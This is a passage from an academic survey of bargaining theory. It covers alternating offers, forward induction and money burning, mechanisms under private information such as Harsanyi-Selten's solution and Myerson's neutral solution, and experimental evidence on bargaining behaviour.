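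Suppose player 1 wins the running example with a bid of p. Player 2 could refuse and ask for everything, which would be worth 2p, so player 1 must offer 2p and keeps 1 − p². If player 2 had won with the same bid, player 1 would have received p. Player 1 is indifferent between winning and losing when 1 − p² = p, which gives p = 0.618. Player 2 is indifferent at the same bid. Either way, player 1 gets 0.618, which is its Kalai-Smorodinsky share. Binmore and colleagues doubt whether auctioning "fractions of a dictatorship" counts as bargaining in the usual sense.

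Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2004), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, obtain both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions from one mechanism. The players make claims and then bid how strongly they will resist an ultimatum. The lower bidder proposes a compromise, and the other player either accepts it or insists on its original claim, which fails with the probability that the lower bidder chose. If the players can't revise their claims, a greedy claim puts a player at a disadvantage in the bidding to propose, so they moderate their claims until they reach the Nash solution. If they can revise their claims freely, they have no reason for restraint, so both claim the maximum and concede in proportion, which gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

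Unequal patience also changes the outcome of alternating offers. If player 1 discounts the future at 10% a year, player 2 discounts it at 5%, and both value money linearly, player 1's share approaches one-third as the rounds become short. This split maximises a weighted Nash product in which the more patient player has twice the weight. Whether it is an exception to the Nash solution depends on how one measures utility. Someone who discounts money at 10% makes the same choices over time as someone who discounts at 5% and values a share s at √s. If player 1's utility is measured as √s, one-third is the ordinary Nash solution.

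The outcome departs more sharply from the Nash solution when delay has a fixed cost. Suppose player 1 proposes first, and each round of delay costs player 1 one cent and player 2 two cents, whatever their shares. Player 1 then gets the whole dollar. If the costs are reversed, player 1 gets one cent. The cost of waiting no longer rises with what a player stands to receive, so the outcome no longer depends on comparing proportional losses. If the costs are equal, there are again many equilibria.

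Like Zeuthen's rule with small concessions, alternating offers can lead to an outcome that doesn't maximize the Nash product when the product has several peaks. Suppose player 1 values money linearly, while player 2's utility rises by 0.5 per unit of money up to a share of 0.6 and by 2 per unit after that, perhaps because a project needs that much funding to be worthwhile. The Nash product then has one peak at an even split and a higher one where player 2 gets 0.725. If the risk of breakdown is small and the players can't agree on gambles, alternating offers has an equilibrium near each peak, so the players must again choose between equilibria.

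De Jonge (2023), in *A New Bargaining Solution for Finite Offer Spaces*, argues that rational and purely self-interested agents should, in most cases, agree to the deal with the largest sum of utilities rather than the largest product. He assumes that an automated negotiator will take either side of a negotiation equally often. Suppose the two possible deals give the sides utilities of (5, 5) and (9, 2). The first has the larger product, 25 against 18, but an agent that takes each side half the time averages 5 from the first deal and 5.5 from the second. It therefore prefers a rule that selects the larger sum.

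Comparing sums requires a common unit for the two roles. If we double the second side's numbers, the deals (5, 5) and (9, 2) become (5, 10) and (9, 4), and the first deal now has the larger sum as well as the larger product. An agent's designer can supply a common unit by adding up the agent's scores across negotiations. But an agent that always represents employers has no reason to count what it would have gained on the union's side.

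## Forward induction and burning money

Forward induction means reading an opponent's earlier move as a rational choice that reveals what the opponent intends to do next. For example, a player who gives up something valuable in order to bargain may reveal how they intend to bargain. The methods that lead to the Nash solution do not use this kind of inference, which can support very different divisions.

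### The outside-option game

Van Damme explains the idea by adding one move to the earlier game with four coins. Player 1 can take a safe payoff of 2, which leaves player 2 with nothing, or enter the coin game. In the coin game, the players get nothing unless they name the same division, either 3–1 or 1–3. Game theorists call this kind of game a battle of the sexes.

| | Player 2 names 3–1 | Player 2 names 1–3 |
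|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes the safe 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Player 1 enters and names 3–1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 enters and names 1–3 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In one equilibrium, player 1 takes the safe 2 because it expects both players to settle on 1–3 if it enters. This involves no empty threat, since 1–3 is an equilibrium of the coin game. The forward-induction argument against it has six steps:

1. Player 1 can get 2 for certain, so if it is rational it never follows a plan that must pay less.
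2. Entering and naming 1–3 pays at most 1.
3. So if player 1 enters, it plans to name 3–1.
4. Player 2 sees player 1 enter, believes that this was a rational choice, and expects player 1 to name 3–1.
5. Player 2 then gets 1 by naming 3–1 and nothing by naming 1–3, so it names 3–1.
6. Player 1 can foresee this, so it enters and gets 3.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Player 2 could decide that player 1 entered by mistake and will now name 1–3. To prefer naming 3–1, player 2 must be more than 75% sure that player 1 will name it too. Even a refinement that treats mistakes as much rarer when they lose a player more allows player 2 to doubt that player 1 will name 3–1. If player 2 is going to name 1–3, player 1 loses less by entering and naming 1–3 than by entering and naming 3–1. Supporters of forward induction reply that player 2 should look for a rational explanation before assuming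 a mistake, and the only one here is that player 1 plans to name 3–1.

Van Damme also gives an argument that does not require player 2 to interpret player 1's move. Suppose player 1 has a device that takes the safe 2 with probability 60% and otherwise enters and names 3–1. Player 1 could always have randomised like this, so the device should not change the solution. We can redraw the game so that player 1 first decides whether to take the safe 2 outright, and chooses between the device and the two divisions only after declining it. At this second stage, the device gives player 1 an average of 1.2 if player 2 names 1–3 and 2.4 if player 2 names 3–1. Naming 1–3 gives player 1 only 1 and 0 in those cases. Player 1 will therefore never name 1–3, so player 2 has to name 3–1. Rejecting this conclusion means accepting that the solution can depend on how we draw the game.

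Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens developed these ideas into a theory of strategic stability in 1986. It requires, among other things, that a solution survive when we delete strategies that no rational player would use. But van Damme argued in *Stable Equilibria and Forward Induction* that stability does not fully capture the logic of forward induction.

### The conflict with Harsanyi and Selten

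Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects the randomised equilibrium of the coin game, worth 0.75 to each player, regardless of what happened before the game. Under the theory, player 1 should therefore take the safe 2. If player 1 enters anyway, player 2 must conclude that player 1 made a mistake. The theory treats a player's decisions at different points as if separate agents made them, so turning down the 2 reveals nothing about what the next agent will do.

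Choosing a different solution for the coin game would not remove the conflict. Suppose a theory always selects 3–1. This agrees with forward induction when player 1 has the safe option. But if player 2 has the option instead, the theory implies that player 2 should take the safe 2, because it would get only 1 in the coin game. By forward induction, player 2 should enter and get 3. A theory that always selects 1–3 fails in the same way when player 1 has the option.

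So forward induction requires different solutions to the same coin game, depending on who turned down the safe payoff. Accepting it means rejecting Harsanyi and Selten's requirement that a game have the same solution in every context. But it allows events before the game to settle the players' conflict over which equilibrium to play when the game's own structure favors neither.

### Burning money

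Player 1 can gain the same advantage without an outside option if it can burn money, which means visibly destroying some of its own payoff before the game. Van Damme studied this possibility, as did Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992) independently in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*.

Suppose player 1 can burn 1 before the coin game, and player 2 sees whether it does. The table shows which strategies the players can rule out in each round, given what they have already ruled out.

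| Round | Strategy ruled out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 burns 1, then names 1–3 | This pays at most 0, and player 1 can guarantee an average of 0.75 by randomising without burning |
| 2 | Player 2 names 1–3 after a burn | Player 1 will name 3–1, so naming 1–3 pays nothing |
| 3 | Player 1 burns nothing, then names 1–3 | This pays at most 1, and burning then naming 3–1 now pays 2 for certain |
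| 4 | Player 2 names 1–3 when player 1 burns nothing | Player 1 will name 3–1 here too |
| 5 | Player 1 burns 1, then names 3–1 | This pays 2, and the same choice without burning pays 3 |

In the only outcome left, player 1 burns nothing and both players name 3–1. Player 1 gets its favourite division because it could have burned money, even though it never does.

The later rounds are less convincing than the first two because player 2 must infer that player 1 will name 3–1 from the fact that player 1 burned nothing, which, unlike burning money, doesn't need an explanation. To draw this inference, player 2 has to work out what burning would have meant and trust that player 1 has worked it out too.

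Ben-Porath and Dekel proved a more general result for finite games. Suppose player 1 has a single best outcome, that outcome is a strict equilibrium, and player 1 can burn any multiple of a small enough amount. Then repeatedly deleting dominated strategies leaves only player 1's best outcome, with no burning.

Player 1 sometimes needs a choice of amounts to burn. In one of their examples, two players get 90 each if both choose A, 72 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 can guarantee an average of 40 by randomising. Burning 33 and choosing B would leave it with at most 39, so burning 33 signals A and leaves it with 57. That does not rule out burning nothing and choosing B, which could pay 72. If player 1 can also burn 16, doing so and choosing B would leave it with at most 56, which is less than 57, so burning 16 signals A as well and leaves it with 74. Since 74 is more than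 72, player 2 can expect A even if player 1 burns nothing.

The option to burn money can also overturn risk dominance. Ben-Porath and Dekel consider a stag hunt in which two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 6 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the one hunting hare gets 7 and the other gets nothing. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant because a hunter who deviates from it unilaterally loses 6, compared with a loss of 2 for deviating from the stag equilibrium.

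Now suppose player 1 can burn 1.5. Burning and then hunting hare yields at most 5.5, while hunting hare without burning guarantees 6. Player 1 would therefore burn only if it planned to hunt stag. Once player 2 understands this, it hunts stag too, and player 1 gets 7.5. Hunting hare without burning yields at most 7, so player 1 hunts stag whether or not it burns, and player 2 joins it. Burning avoids Aumann's objection to mere promises because a player who planned to hunt hare would not burn 1.5.

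### When both players can burn

If both hunters can burn 1.5 at the same time, the argument fails. Ben-Porath and Dekel show that the players can no longer rule out even the outcome where both burn and then hunt hare, which leaves each with 4.5. Each hunter may have expected both to hunt stag only if it alone burned.

In a battle of the sexes where the players take turns to burn money, the last to burn has the advantage, because whatever the first player burns, the second can use the argument in the table to get the equilibrium it prefers. Van Damme adds that when both players can burn money before the coin game, strategic stability requires them to destroy some payoff with positive probability.

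The outside-option argument can also fail when the other player can burn money. In another of Ben-Porath and Dekel's examples, player 1 can take a safe 2 or enter a game with equilibria worth (5, 1) and (1, 5). After player 1 enters, player 2 can burn 2. If it does, it must be aiming for the equilibrium that gives it 5, because the other would leave it with −1. Player 1 then has to give way. Player 2 gets 3 by burning and only 1 by accepting player 1's favourite equilibrium, so it burns. Player 1 would end up with 1 by entering, so it takes the safe 2.

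Ben-Porath and Dekel conclude that signalling future actions is problematic in practice, since usually both sides can incur costs.

### Before and between negotiations

Forward induction often leaves many divisions open when the players can choose from a full range. In the earlier case, player 1 has an outside option worth 0.36 of a dollar, and Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives player 1 a share of 0.6. If player 1 turns the option down, player 2 can infer only that player 1 expects more than 0.36, so shares of 0.4 and 0.9 both remain possible.

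The option to burn money gives an exact but extreme prediction. Suppose the players in the running example play the unanimity game in whole cents, and every proposal leaves each of them at least one cent. If only player 1 can burn money, in small enough steps, player 1 gets 99 cents by Ben-Porath and Dekel's theorem. If only player 2 can burn money, player 1 gets one cent. Neither result depends on the Nash solution, which gives player 1 67 cents.

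In their own bargaining example, a worker is worth either 1 or 2 to a firm, and only she knows which. She can first buy education, which doesn't raise her productivity. She and the firm then each name a wage in steps of 0.1, and she gets the job at the wage she named if the firm offers at least as much. Their forward-induction test selects a wage of 0.9 for the less productive worker and 1.9 for the more productive one, leaving the firm with 0.1 in either case. The more productive worker buys some education only to prove her productivity, and her bargaining advantage comes from the education she could have bought.

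Players who meet repeatedly can also make a sacrifice by refusing an agreement. Suppose two players expect to play the coin game twice and settle on 3–1 both times, which would give player 2 a total of 2. If player 2 names 1–3 in the first game, it gets nothing in that game. It can gain overall only by getting 3 in the second, so player 1 should expect player 2 to name 1–3 again and should agree to that split. Player 2 then gets a total of 3, so settling on 3–1 both times is not stable. Van Damme uses this example to argue that strategic stability may rule out many of the equilibria of repeated games.

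### Burning money during negotiations

Avery and Zemsky (1994) show in *Money Burning and Multiple Equilibria in Bargaining* that letting players burn money between offers can create new equilibria, including some with delay, instead of selecting a single equilibrium.

A version of the alternating-offers game shows how this can happen. Suppose both players value money linearly, each round of delay reduces its value by 1%, and player 1 makes the first offer. Without burning, player 1 gets 0.503 of the money. Now suppose player 1 can destroy a tenth of the remaining money whenever player 2 refuses an offer, much as a union can destroy some of a firm's profits by striking.

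If the players expect burning to change nothing, player 1 never burns and still gets 0.503. But in another equilibrium, player 1 burns after every refusal by player 2. A refusal then costs player 2 far more than a refusal by player 1 costs player 1. If x is player 1's share when it proposes, player 2 accepts as long as

1 − x ≥ 0.99 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.99x).

The largest x that meets this condition is about 0.924. Player 2 accepts at once, so player 1 never has to burn anything.

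The threat is credible because both players expect player 1 to do worse by not carrying it out. If player 1 burns money as expected, the favourable equilibrium continues and player 1 gets about 82% of the money available before the burning. If player 1 doesn't burn it, both players switch to the nearly even equilibrium, which gives player 1 about 50%.

The same switching can sustain delay. Suppose the players expect no agreement in the first round and a 70–30 split in player 1's favour in the second. If player 1 makes a serious offer in the first round, both players switch to the nearly even equilibrium, so player 1 does better by waiting. If player 2 offers less than 0.7 in the second round, both switch to the equilibrium that gives player 1 most of the money. With these numbers, even a delay of 50 rounds can be part of an equilibrium, although about 40% of the value is lost by then.

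In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) found similar effects when a separate game determines the players' payoffs in each round without agreement. If the players are patient enough, there can be several equilibria, some with delay, even though both players are fully rational and know everything about the game. In other cases, the only equilibrium has immediate agreement.

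These results are consistent with the ones about burning money before a game, because subgame perfection lets the players respond to burning in whatever way they both expect, while forward induction requires them to look for a rational purpose behind it.

### Do people read the signal?

Cooper and colleagues tested the outside-option argument in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (1993). One player chose between taking a certain payoff and playing a battle of the sexes. The option changed how people played, but the experiment gave only limited support to forward induction. Offering the option to only one player also set that player apart, which may have made that player's preferred equilibrium the obvious one to expect.

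Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, found that players burned money only about 6% of the time. When people saw the game as a sequence of moves, the player who could burn money had an advantage. But a player who chose first between two identical games had a similar advantage, so people seemed to respond more to who moved first than to the signal. When they saw the game as a table of payoffs, the advantage disappeared. The argument from redrawing the game assumes that such differences in presentation should not matter.

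Deliberately burning money can still affect how an opponent plays. In a laboratory game that used a simple picture instead of a payoff table, players burned money in 37.5% of rounds, and their opponents conceded more often after a deliberate burn than after one imposed by chance. There was weaker evidence that having the option to burn money helped players who didn't use it, which is the theory's most striking prediction.

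In *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, Balkenborg and Nagel (2015) tested forward induction against Harsanyi and Selten's theory. Two players could divide 12 points either 9–3 or 6–6, and got nothing if their choices differed. In about half the rounds, player 1 could instead take 7 points and leave player 2 with 4. Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects 6–6 in the bargaining game, so player 1 should take the 7. By forward induction, player 1 would give up the 7 only to get 9, so player 2 should accept 9–3.

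The experiment involved 154 students in 13 sessions, and the main part of each session had 50 rounds. Without the option, the students agreed on 6–6 in 86% of plays. With it, player 1 took the 7 points 88% of the time, and fewer than 2% of plays ended in the outcome that forward induction predicts.

Turning down the option did change how both players behaved. Players in role 1 who entered proposed 9–3 in 57% of cases, compared with 11% when there was no option. But players in role 2 went along with 9–3 in only 18% of cases, up from 4%. Entering and proposing 9–3 was better than taking the safe 7 only if player 2 went along at least 78% of the time. At 18%, it was worth about 1.6 points on average.

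Fairness may explain part of this result. If more than two-ninths of the people in role 2 would rather get nothing than accept 9–3, even a player 1 who expects everyone else to follow the signal should take the 7. Balkenborg and Nagel cite an estimate, based on experiments with take-it-or-leave-it offers, that 40–70% of people would reject such a split. They also note that forward induction has done much better in a symmetric battle of the sexes, which has no equal split to attract the players.

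Players showed some sign of learning. In sessions where more players had turned down the option and proposed 9–3, players in role 2 were more willing to accept 9–3 in the final five rounds, but never willing enough to make entering worthwhile.

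## Bargaining when the parties have private information

Except for global games, where the private errors shrink to zero, the theories so far assume that the players know each other's utilities. Real bargainers often know much less. A union may not know how long a firm can survive a strike, and a buyer may not know the lowest price a seller would take. A solution then has to specify an outcome for everything the parties might privately know and give them a reason to reveal what they know.

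### Types and honest reports

A type is one possible version of a player's private information, such as the value a buyer puts on a house. Each player knows its own type but only the probabilities of the other player's possible types. A mechanism is a rule that turns the players' reports of their types into an outcome. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each player does best by reporting honestly when the other does.

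Whatever players can achieve in an equilibrium of a bargaining game, under any rules, they can also achieve with an incentive-compatible mechanism. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) explain why in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. A mediator could ask both players for their types and then carry out the strategies those types would have used in that equilibrium. Neither player would have a reason to lie to the mediator, because anyone who gained by lying would also have gained by changing strategy in the original game.

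Whether a party accepts an agreement also depends on when she judges it. Suppose a rule takes $1 from sellers with low costs and gives $3 to sellers with high costs, and the two are equally likely. At the ex ante stage, a seller doesn't yet know her costs, so she expects to gain $1 and accepts. At the interim stage, she knows her own costs and refuses if they are low. At the ex post stage, everyone's type is known. Bargainers usually know their own types when they start bargaining, so most of the theory deals with the interim stage.

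### Sealed bids

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a trading rule in which a buyer and a seller each write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Suppose the object is worth b to the buyer and s to the seller, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2b/3 + 1/12.

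A seller with a value of 0.2 then asks for about 0.38. A buyer with a value of 0.6 bids about 0.48, and they trade. A buyer with a value of 0.4 bids 0.35, so they don't trade, though both would gain at a price of 0.3. In general, they trade only if the buyer's value b is at least 1/4 above the seller's value s. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) reports that this captures 84% of the possible gains. In about 22% of cases, the players can infer from the two prices that a trade would benefit both of them, but the rules don't allow it.

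There are many other equilibria. For example, both players may expect 0.5 to be the only acceptable price. Buyers with values above 0.5 then bid 0.5 and other buyers bid 0, while sellers with values below 0.5 ask for 0.5 and other sellers ask for 1. This captures 75% of the possible gains from trade, but only 27% if the expected price is 0.9. If buyers always bid 0 and sellers always ask for 1, nobody ever trades, and neither side can gain by changing its price alone. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria, which range from the most efficient possible, given the players' incentives to misstate their values, to those with no gains.

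People seem to do better than this range suggests. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, subjects captured a large part of the gains, and their bids broadly fitted the linear equilibrium. With the uniform values above, no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game has higher expected gains than this one, but that is a special case. In *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) allowed the price to be any fixed weighted average of the two bids and found that the equilibria are ex ante inefficient for almost all beliefs.

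### A limit on efficient trade

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no change of rules can remove these losses entirely. They assumed that the traders are risk-neutral, that their values are independent, and that each value can fall anywhere in a range. If the two ranges overlap, so that either trader might value the object more, no incentive-compatible mechanism can produce trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher, unless an outsider pays a subsidy or some type of trader expects to lose by taking part.

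Ausubel and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose that whenever b is above s, the buyer pays s and the seller receives b. Each trader then gains b − s, the whole benefit of the trade, so neither has a reason to lie. But someone has to supply the difference of b − s, which averages one-sixth in the example with values from 0 to 1. An entry fee cannot cover it, because a buyer with a value of 0 or a seller with a value of 1 expects no gain and would refuse to pay. Any other honest and efficient mechanism gives each type the same expected payoff, plus or minus a constant, so it has the same deficit.

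If the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's highest, a fixed price in between allows every beneficial trade. A fixed price can also do this when only a few values are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, and they trade at a price of 2 whenever both are willing.

A selection theory for bargaining with private information cannot always require full efficiency. It has to select among mechanisms that are incentive efficient, meaning that no other incentive-compatible mechanism would make every type better off.

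### Harsanyi and Selten's first solution

Harsanyi and Selten extended the Nash solution to private information in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, published sixteen years before their general theory. Their solution maximises a generalised Nash product. To calculate it, we raise the expected gain of each type of each player to the power of that type's probability, then multiply the results. With one type per player, this is the ordinary Nash product.

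In *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020) give the example of a laptop maker and a chip supplier negotiating how to share a future profit. The supplier will have either an old or a new chip, and the laptop maker will have either old or new components. Each knows only its own type and considers the other's two types equally likely. The profit is $12 million with old components, whichever chip they use. With new components, it is $9 million with the old chip and $15 million with the new one. The laptop maker is risk-neutral, and the supplier's utility is the square root of its money. Both types will be visible when production starts, so the contract can depend on them and neither firm can lie about its type.

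If the profit were known, the Nash solution would give the supplier a third of it. But the supplier dislikes risk, and a contract that always pays a third makes its income depend on the laptop maker's components. A supplier with an old chip would prefer a certain $3.49 million to an even chance of $3 million or $4 million, which averages $3.5 million. A supplier with a new chip would likewise prefer a certain $4.49 million to an even chance of $4 million or $5 million. Fixed payments of these amounts make every type better off, so applying the Nash solution separately to each case is inefficient at the interim stage.

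The generalised Nash product is largest when the supplier gets $4 million in every case. Suppose the contract pays a for an old chip and c for a new one, in millions. Both types of laptop maker expect to keep 12 − (a + c)/2, so the product is

(12 − (a + c)/2) · a^(1/4) · c^(1/4),

which is largest at a = c = 4.

Harsanyi and Selten derived the product from axioms, and it has natural counterparts of Nash's four properties. A further axiom requires that the solution stay the same if the theorist lists one type under two names, with the same utilities and beliefs. This helps to explain why the exponents are the types' probabilities. When a type with probability 0.6 and expected gain g is split into two types with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, the product contains g^0.2 · g^0.4, which still equals g^0.6.

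The splitting axiom is a stronger assumption than it appears, because splitting a type can change which outcomes are possible. Van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, construct a mechanism that depends on whether the players report the same version of a split type. The players then face a problem of coordinating on versions that differ only in name.

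### Myerson's neutral solution

A party that argues for the mechanism it likes best may reveal its type. For example, a party may have a poor fallback that the other side cannot verify. It would like a deal with no risk of breakdown, but asking for one suggests that its fallback is poor, and the other side can then offer less. Van Damme and Lang describe a model by Kim (2017) in which two parties with unverifiable fallbacks choose a mediator. To avoid revealing their type, parties of every type propose the mediator that the strong type prefers, even though another mediator would be better on average. Bargaining therefore involves a compromise between the possible types of one player, as well as between the two players.

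Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, built a solution around such compromises, now called the neutral solution. It rests on three axioms:

- Probability invariance: the solution depends on probabilities and utilities only through their products, since only the products affect anyone's decisions.
- Extension: this adapts the independence of irrelevant alternatives to mechanisms.
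- Random dictatorship: suppose each player, if it could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, would have a best offer that stands up to whatever the other infers from it. If tossing a coin to decide who makes the offer is efficient, that coin toss is a solution.

These axioms specify which mechanisms must count as solutions. The third identifies some directly, and the others extend them to related problems. Because the axioms do not exclude other mechanisms, larger sets can also satisfy them. Myerson takes the smallest set that does, which contains only the mechanisms the axioms require.

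In the laptop example, under the neutral solution, the supplier gets $3.5 million for an old chip and $4.5 million for a new one. Each payment is a third of the expected profit, which is $10.5 million with an old chip and $13.5 million with a new one. Under Harsanyi and Selten's solution, both types of supplier get the same payment, because an extra dollar for either type costs the laptop maker the same amount.

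Myerson's neutral solution satisfies probability invariance, but Harsanyi and Selten's solution does not. Suppose the probability of an old chip rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the laptop maker's utility is multiplied by 2/3 whenever the chip is old and by 2 whenever it is new. The laptop maker's expected utility from any contract is the same as before, because 3/4 × 2/3 and 1/4 × 2 both equal 1/2. The supplier knows which chip it has, so nothing changes for it either. But the exponents in the generalised Nash product change, and Harsanyi and Selten's solution now sets the price at $6 million for an old chip and $2 million for a new one. The neutral solution's prices stay at $3.5 million and $4.5 million. This seems a strong reason to prefer Myerson's solution, since neither player's decisions could distinguish the two versions of the problem.

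### A private fallback

When nobody can verify the players' types, players may have reason to misreport them. Suppose two risk-neutral players are dividing a dollar. If they fail to agree, player 1 gets nothing and player 2 gets either nothing or 62.5 cents, with equal probability. Only player 2 knows which. Both players know that an agreement always yields a larger total payoff than disagreement.

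If player 2 could get a larger share simply by claiming to have the fallback, it would always make the claim. Maximising the generalised Nash product prevents this by adding a risk of breakdown. A player 2 that reports no fallback gets 62.5 cents for certain. One that reports the fallback gets 83.3 cents with probability three-quarters, and otherwise there is no deal. A player 2 without the fallback expects 62.5 cents from either report, so it has no reason to lie. The best deal without breakdowns would give player 2 about 76 cents whether or not it has the fallback, but the product would be slightly smaller (0.077 instead of 0.078).

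The random-dictatorship axiom gives a neutral solution. If player 1 could dictate, it would demand the whole dollar. A player 2 without the fallback would lose nothing by accepting, so player 1 would average 50 cents, more than the 37.5 cents it would get from an offer that both types would accept. If player 2 could dictate, it would take the whole dollar. Choosing the dictator by a coin toss is incentive efficient, so it is a neutral solution.

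| | Harsanyi and Selten (1972) | Neutral solution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal if player 2 has the fallback | 75% | 50% |
| Player 1's expected gain | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| Player 2's expected gain without the fallback | 62.5 cents | 50 cents |
| Player 2's expected gain over its fallback, if it has one | 15.6 cents | 18.8 cents |

The neutral solution is better for the type of player 2 that other types want to imitate. Myerson's concept of virtual utility explains how this solution can be efficient even though bargaining breaks down so often. *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information* (Salamanca 2018) describes virtual utility as exaggerating the difference between a player's true type and the types that would be tempted to imitate it.

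For a player 2 with the fallback who gets a share y, the formula in this example is

virtual gain = (0.8 × (y − 0.625) − 0.3 × y) / 0.5 = y − 1.

The 0.8 is the weight on the strong type's real gain, and the 0.5 is that type's probability. The 0.3 is the weight on the honesty constraint, and it multiplies what a player 2 without the fallback would get by imitating the strong type. In virtual terms, the fallback is worth the whole dollar instead of 62.5 cents, because every improvement in the strong type's deal makes lying more attractive to the weak type. A deal with the strong type therefore creates no virtual gain over breakdown.

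A deal with the weak type creates a virtual gain of one dollar. The neutral solution splits the expected virtual gains equally, so the weak type expects 50 cents and player 1, who meets that type half the time, expects 25 cents.

### Walking away from a known gain

Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 method can also favour disagreement. Suppose the players play the unanimity game and player 2's fallback is either nothing or 90 cents. In one equilibrium, everyone names a split that gives player 2 95 cents. In another, player 1 and a player 2 with no fallback name an even split, and a player 2 with the 90-cent fallback takes it. We can compare these equilibria by treating each type of player 2 as a separate player and starting from the same kind of prior guess as in a game with known payoffs.

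Player 1 expects 25 cents from the even-split equilibrium and 5 from the unequal one, so the guess is that player 1 will name the unequal split with a probability of only 17%. A player 2 without the fallback then expects about 42 cents from naming the even split and 16 from naming the unequal one. Player 1 also does better by naming the even split, expecting about 9 cents rather than 4. The comparison favours the even split over this unequal split and over every other division that both types of player 2 would accept. Yet under the even split the players fail to agree half the time, although a deal could make both better off.

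Van Damme and Lang consider such outcomes a serious weakness in the 1972 and 1984 solutions. Once breakdown has revealed that player 2 has the fallback, both players would gain by renegotiating. If they expect to renegotiate, player 2 has a reason to claim the fallback falsely, and the original mechanism fails.

But Van Damme and Lang prove that if the players avoid breakdown by always reaching an efficient agreement, their expected payoffs from it often cannot depend on their private fallbacks. This holds whenever the fallbacks are independent. It also holds for correlated fallbacks if every combination of fallbacks is possible and the efficient agreements form a straight line in utility, as when risk-neutral players divide money. The result qualifies the advice in the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes* to improve one's alternative to a deal, because a better alternative may not bring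 better terms if the other side cannot verify it.

Van Damme and Lang conclude that there is still no good solution for players who cannot commit to walking away. The solutions of 1972 and 1984 fit better when a mediator or a binding contract can enforce the breakdown.

### Deriving the neutral solution from a game

De Clippel and colleagues asked whether bargainers would reach the neutral solution without a mediator. In their game, each player proposes a contract that can depend on both players' types. After seeing the proposals, each player either insists on its own or is willing to accept the other's. If both are willing, a coin toss decides which contract takes effect. If only one insists, its contract usually takes effect, but bargaining may break down. If both insist, they get nothing.

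They studied equilibria in which the players always agree, and let the risk from one-sided insistence shrink to zero. Under mild conditions, every interim-efficient outcome that remains is a version of Myerson's solution, which rules out Harsanyi and Selten's solution. Inefficient outcomes can also survive, including the contract that pays the supplier a third of the profit in every case. Ruling these out requires restricting beliefs further, so that a player's proposal cannot signal anything the player does not know. The game also assumes that types become verifiable, so it supports Myerson's balance between types but does not test how he handles what must be given up to keep players honest.

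In *Bargaining with Mechanisms* (Pęski 2024), types remain unverifiable, and two players bargain over a single good that each values at one of two levels. In each round, a randomly chosen player can propose any mechanism, including a menu of options or a procedure such as "you divide and I choose". When the players are patient, their expected payoffs before they learn their types are the same in every equilibrium. The outcome matches the neutral solution exactly when it is ex post efficient. Otherwise, some gain is left over after each player receives what its chances to propose guarantee. Pęski's game gives all of this gain to the player whose lower possible value is smaller, while the neutral solution gives it to the other player.

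The evidence for the neutral solution is therefore mixed, and the solution is difficult to use in practice. The smallest set that meets Myerson's axioms always contains a solution but may contain several, which leaves the players with another selection problem. The neutral solution is also harder to compute than Harsanyi and Selten's, which only requires maximising a single product. A player has to find the neutral mechanism together with the weights and the multipliers on the incentive constraints, because the mechanism depends on them and they depend on it.

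Both solutions also usually start from a common prior, a single set of probabilities for the types that both players accept. Salamanca points out that this assumption loses no generality under probability invariance, because one can rewrite a problem with conflicting beliefs as an equivalent one with a common prior. Harsanyi and Selten's solution does not satisfy probability invariance, since its exponents are the prior probabilities themselves. Even for the neutral solution, both players need to know which types are possible and what each type believes. Two strangers who start with different assumptions about these may calculate different agreements.

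## Predicting the split that people choose

The theories so far mostly describe ideally rational players, or populations that settle on a custom over a very long time. Two models of limited reasoning are meant to describe more closely what people do in a single game. In a quantal response equilibrium, people make errors and allow for each other's errors. In the level-k model, they think only a few steps ahead. Bargaining experiments show that the split also depends heavily on what the parties know about each other's prizes and which division they have come to expect.

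### Better choices more often

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assumed that players choose better actions more often, but not always. In the most common version of their model, a player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(b)).

Here u(a) is the expected payoff from a, and the sum covers all the player's actions. The number λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows its play approaches an exact best reply. This is the logit rule from the models of learning populations, with the added condition that each player's expectations correctly include the other's errors.

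In van Damme's stag hunt, each player hunts stag half the time at λ = 0. The figure falls to about 40% at λ = 0.5, 20% at λ = 1 and 2% at λ = 2.

In the demand game, errors make players cautious, because a player loses more by asking for too much than by asking for too little. *The Nash Demand Game Revisited* (2000) calculates this effect for two risk-neutral players who divide one unit. When the precision parameter λ is 1, play is almost random. At λ = 10, roughly the value that earlier experiments on other games suggest, the average demand is only 0.431, and each player expects to earn 0.316. At λ = 20, the average demand rises to 0.451 and expected earnings to 0.436.

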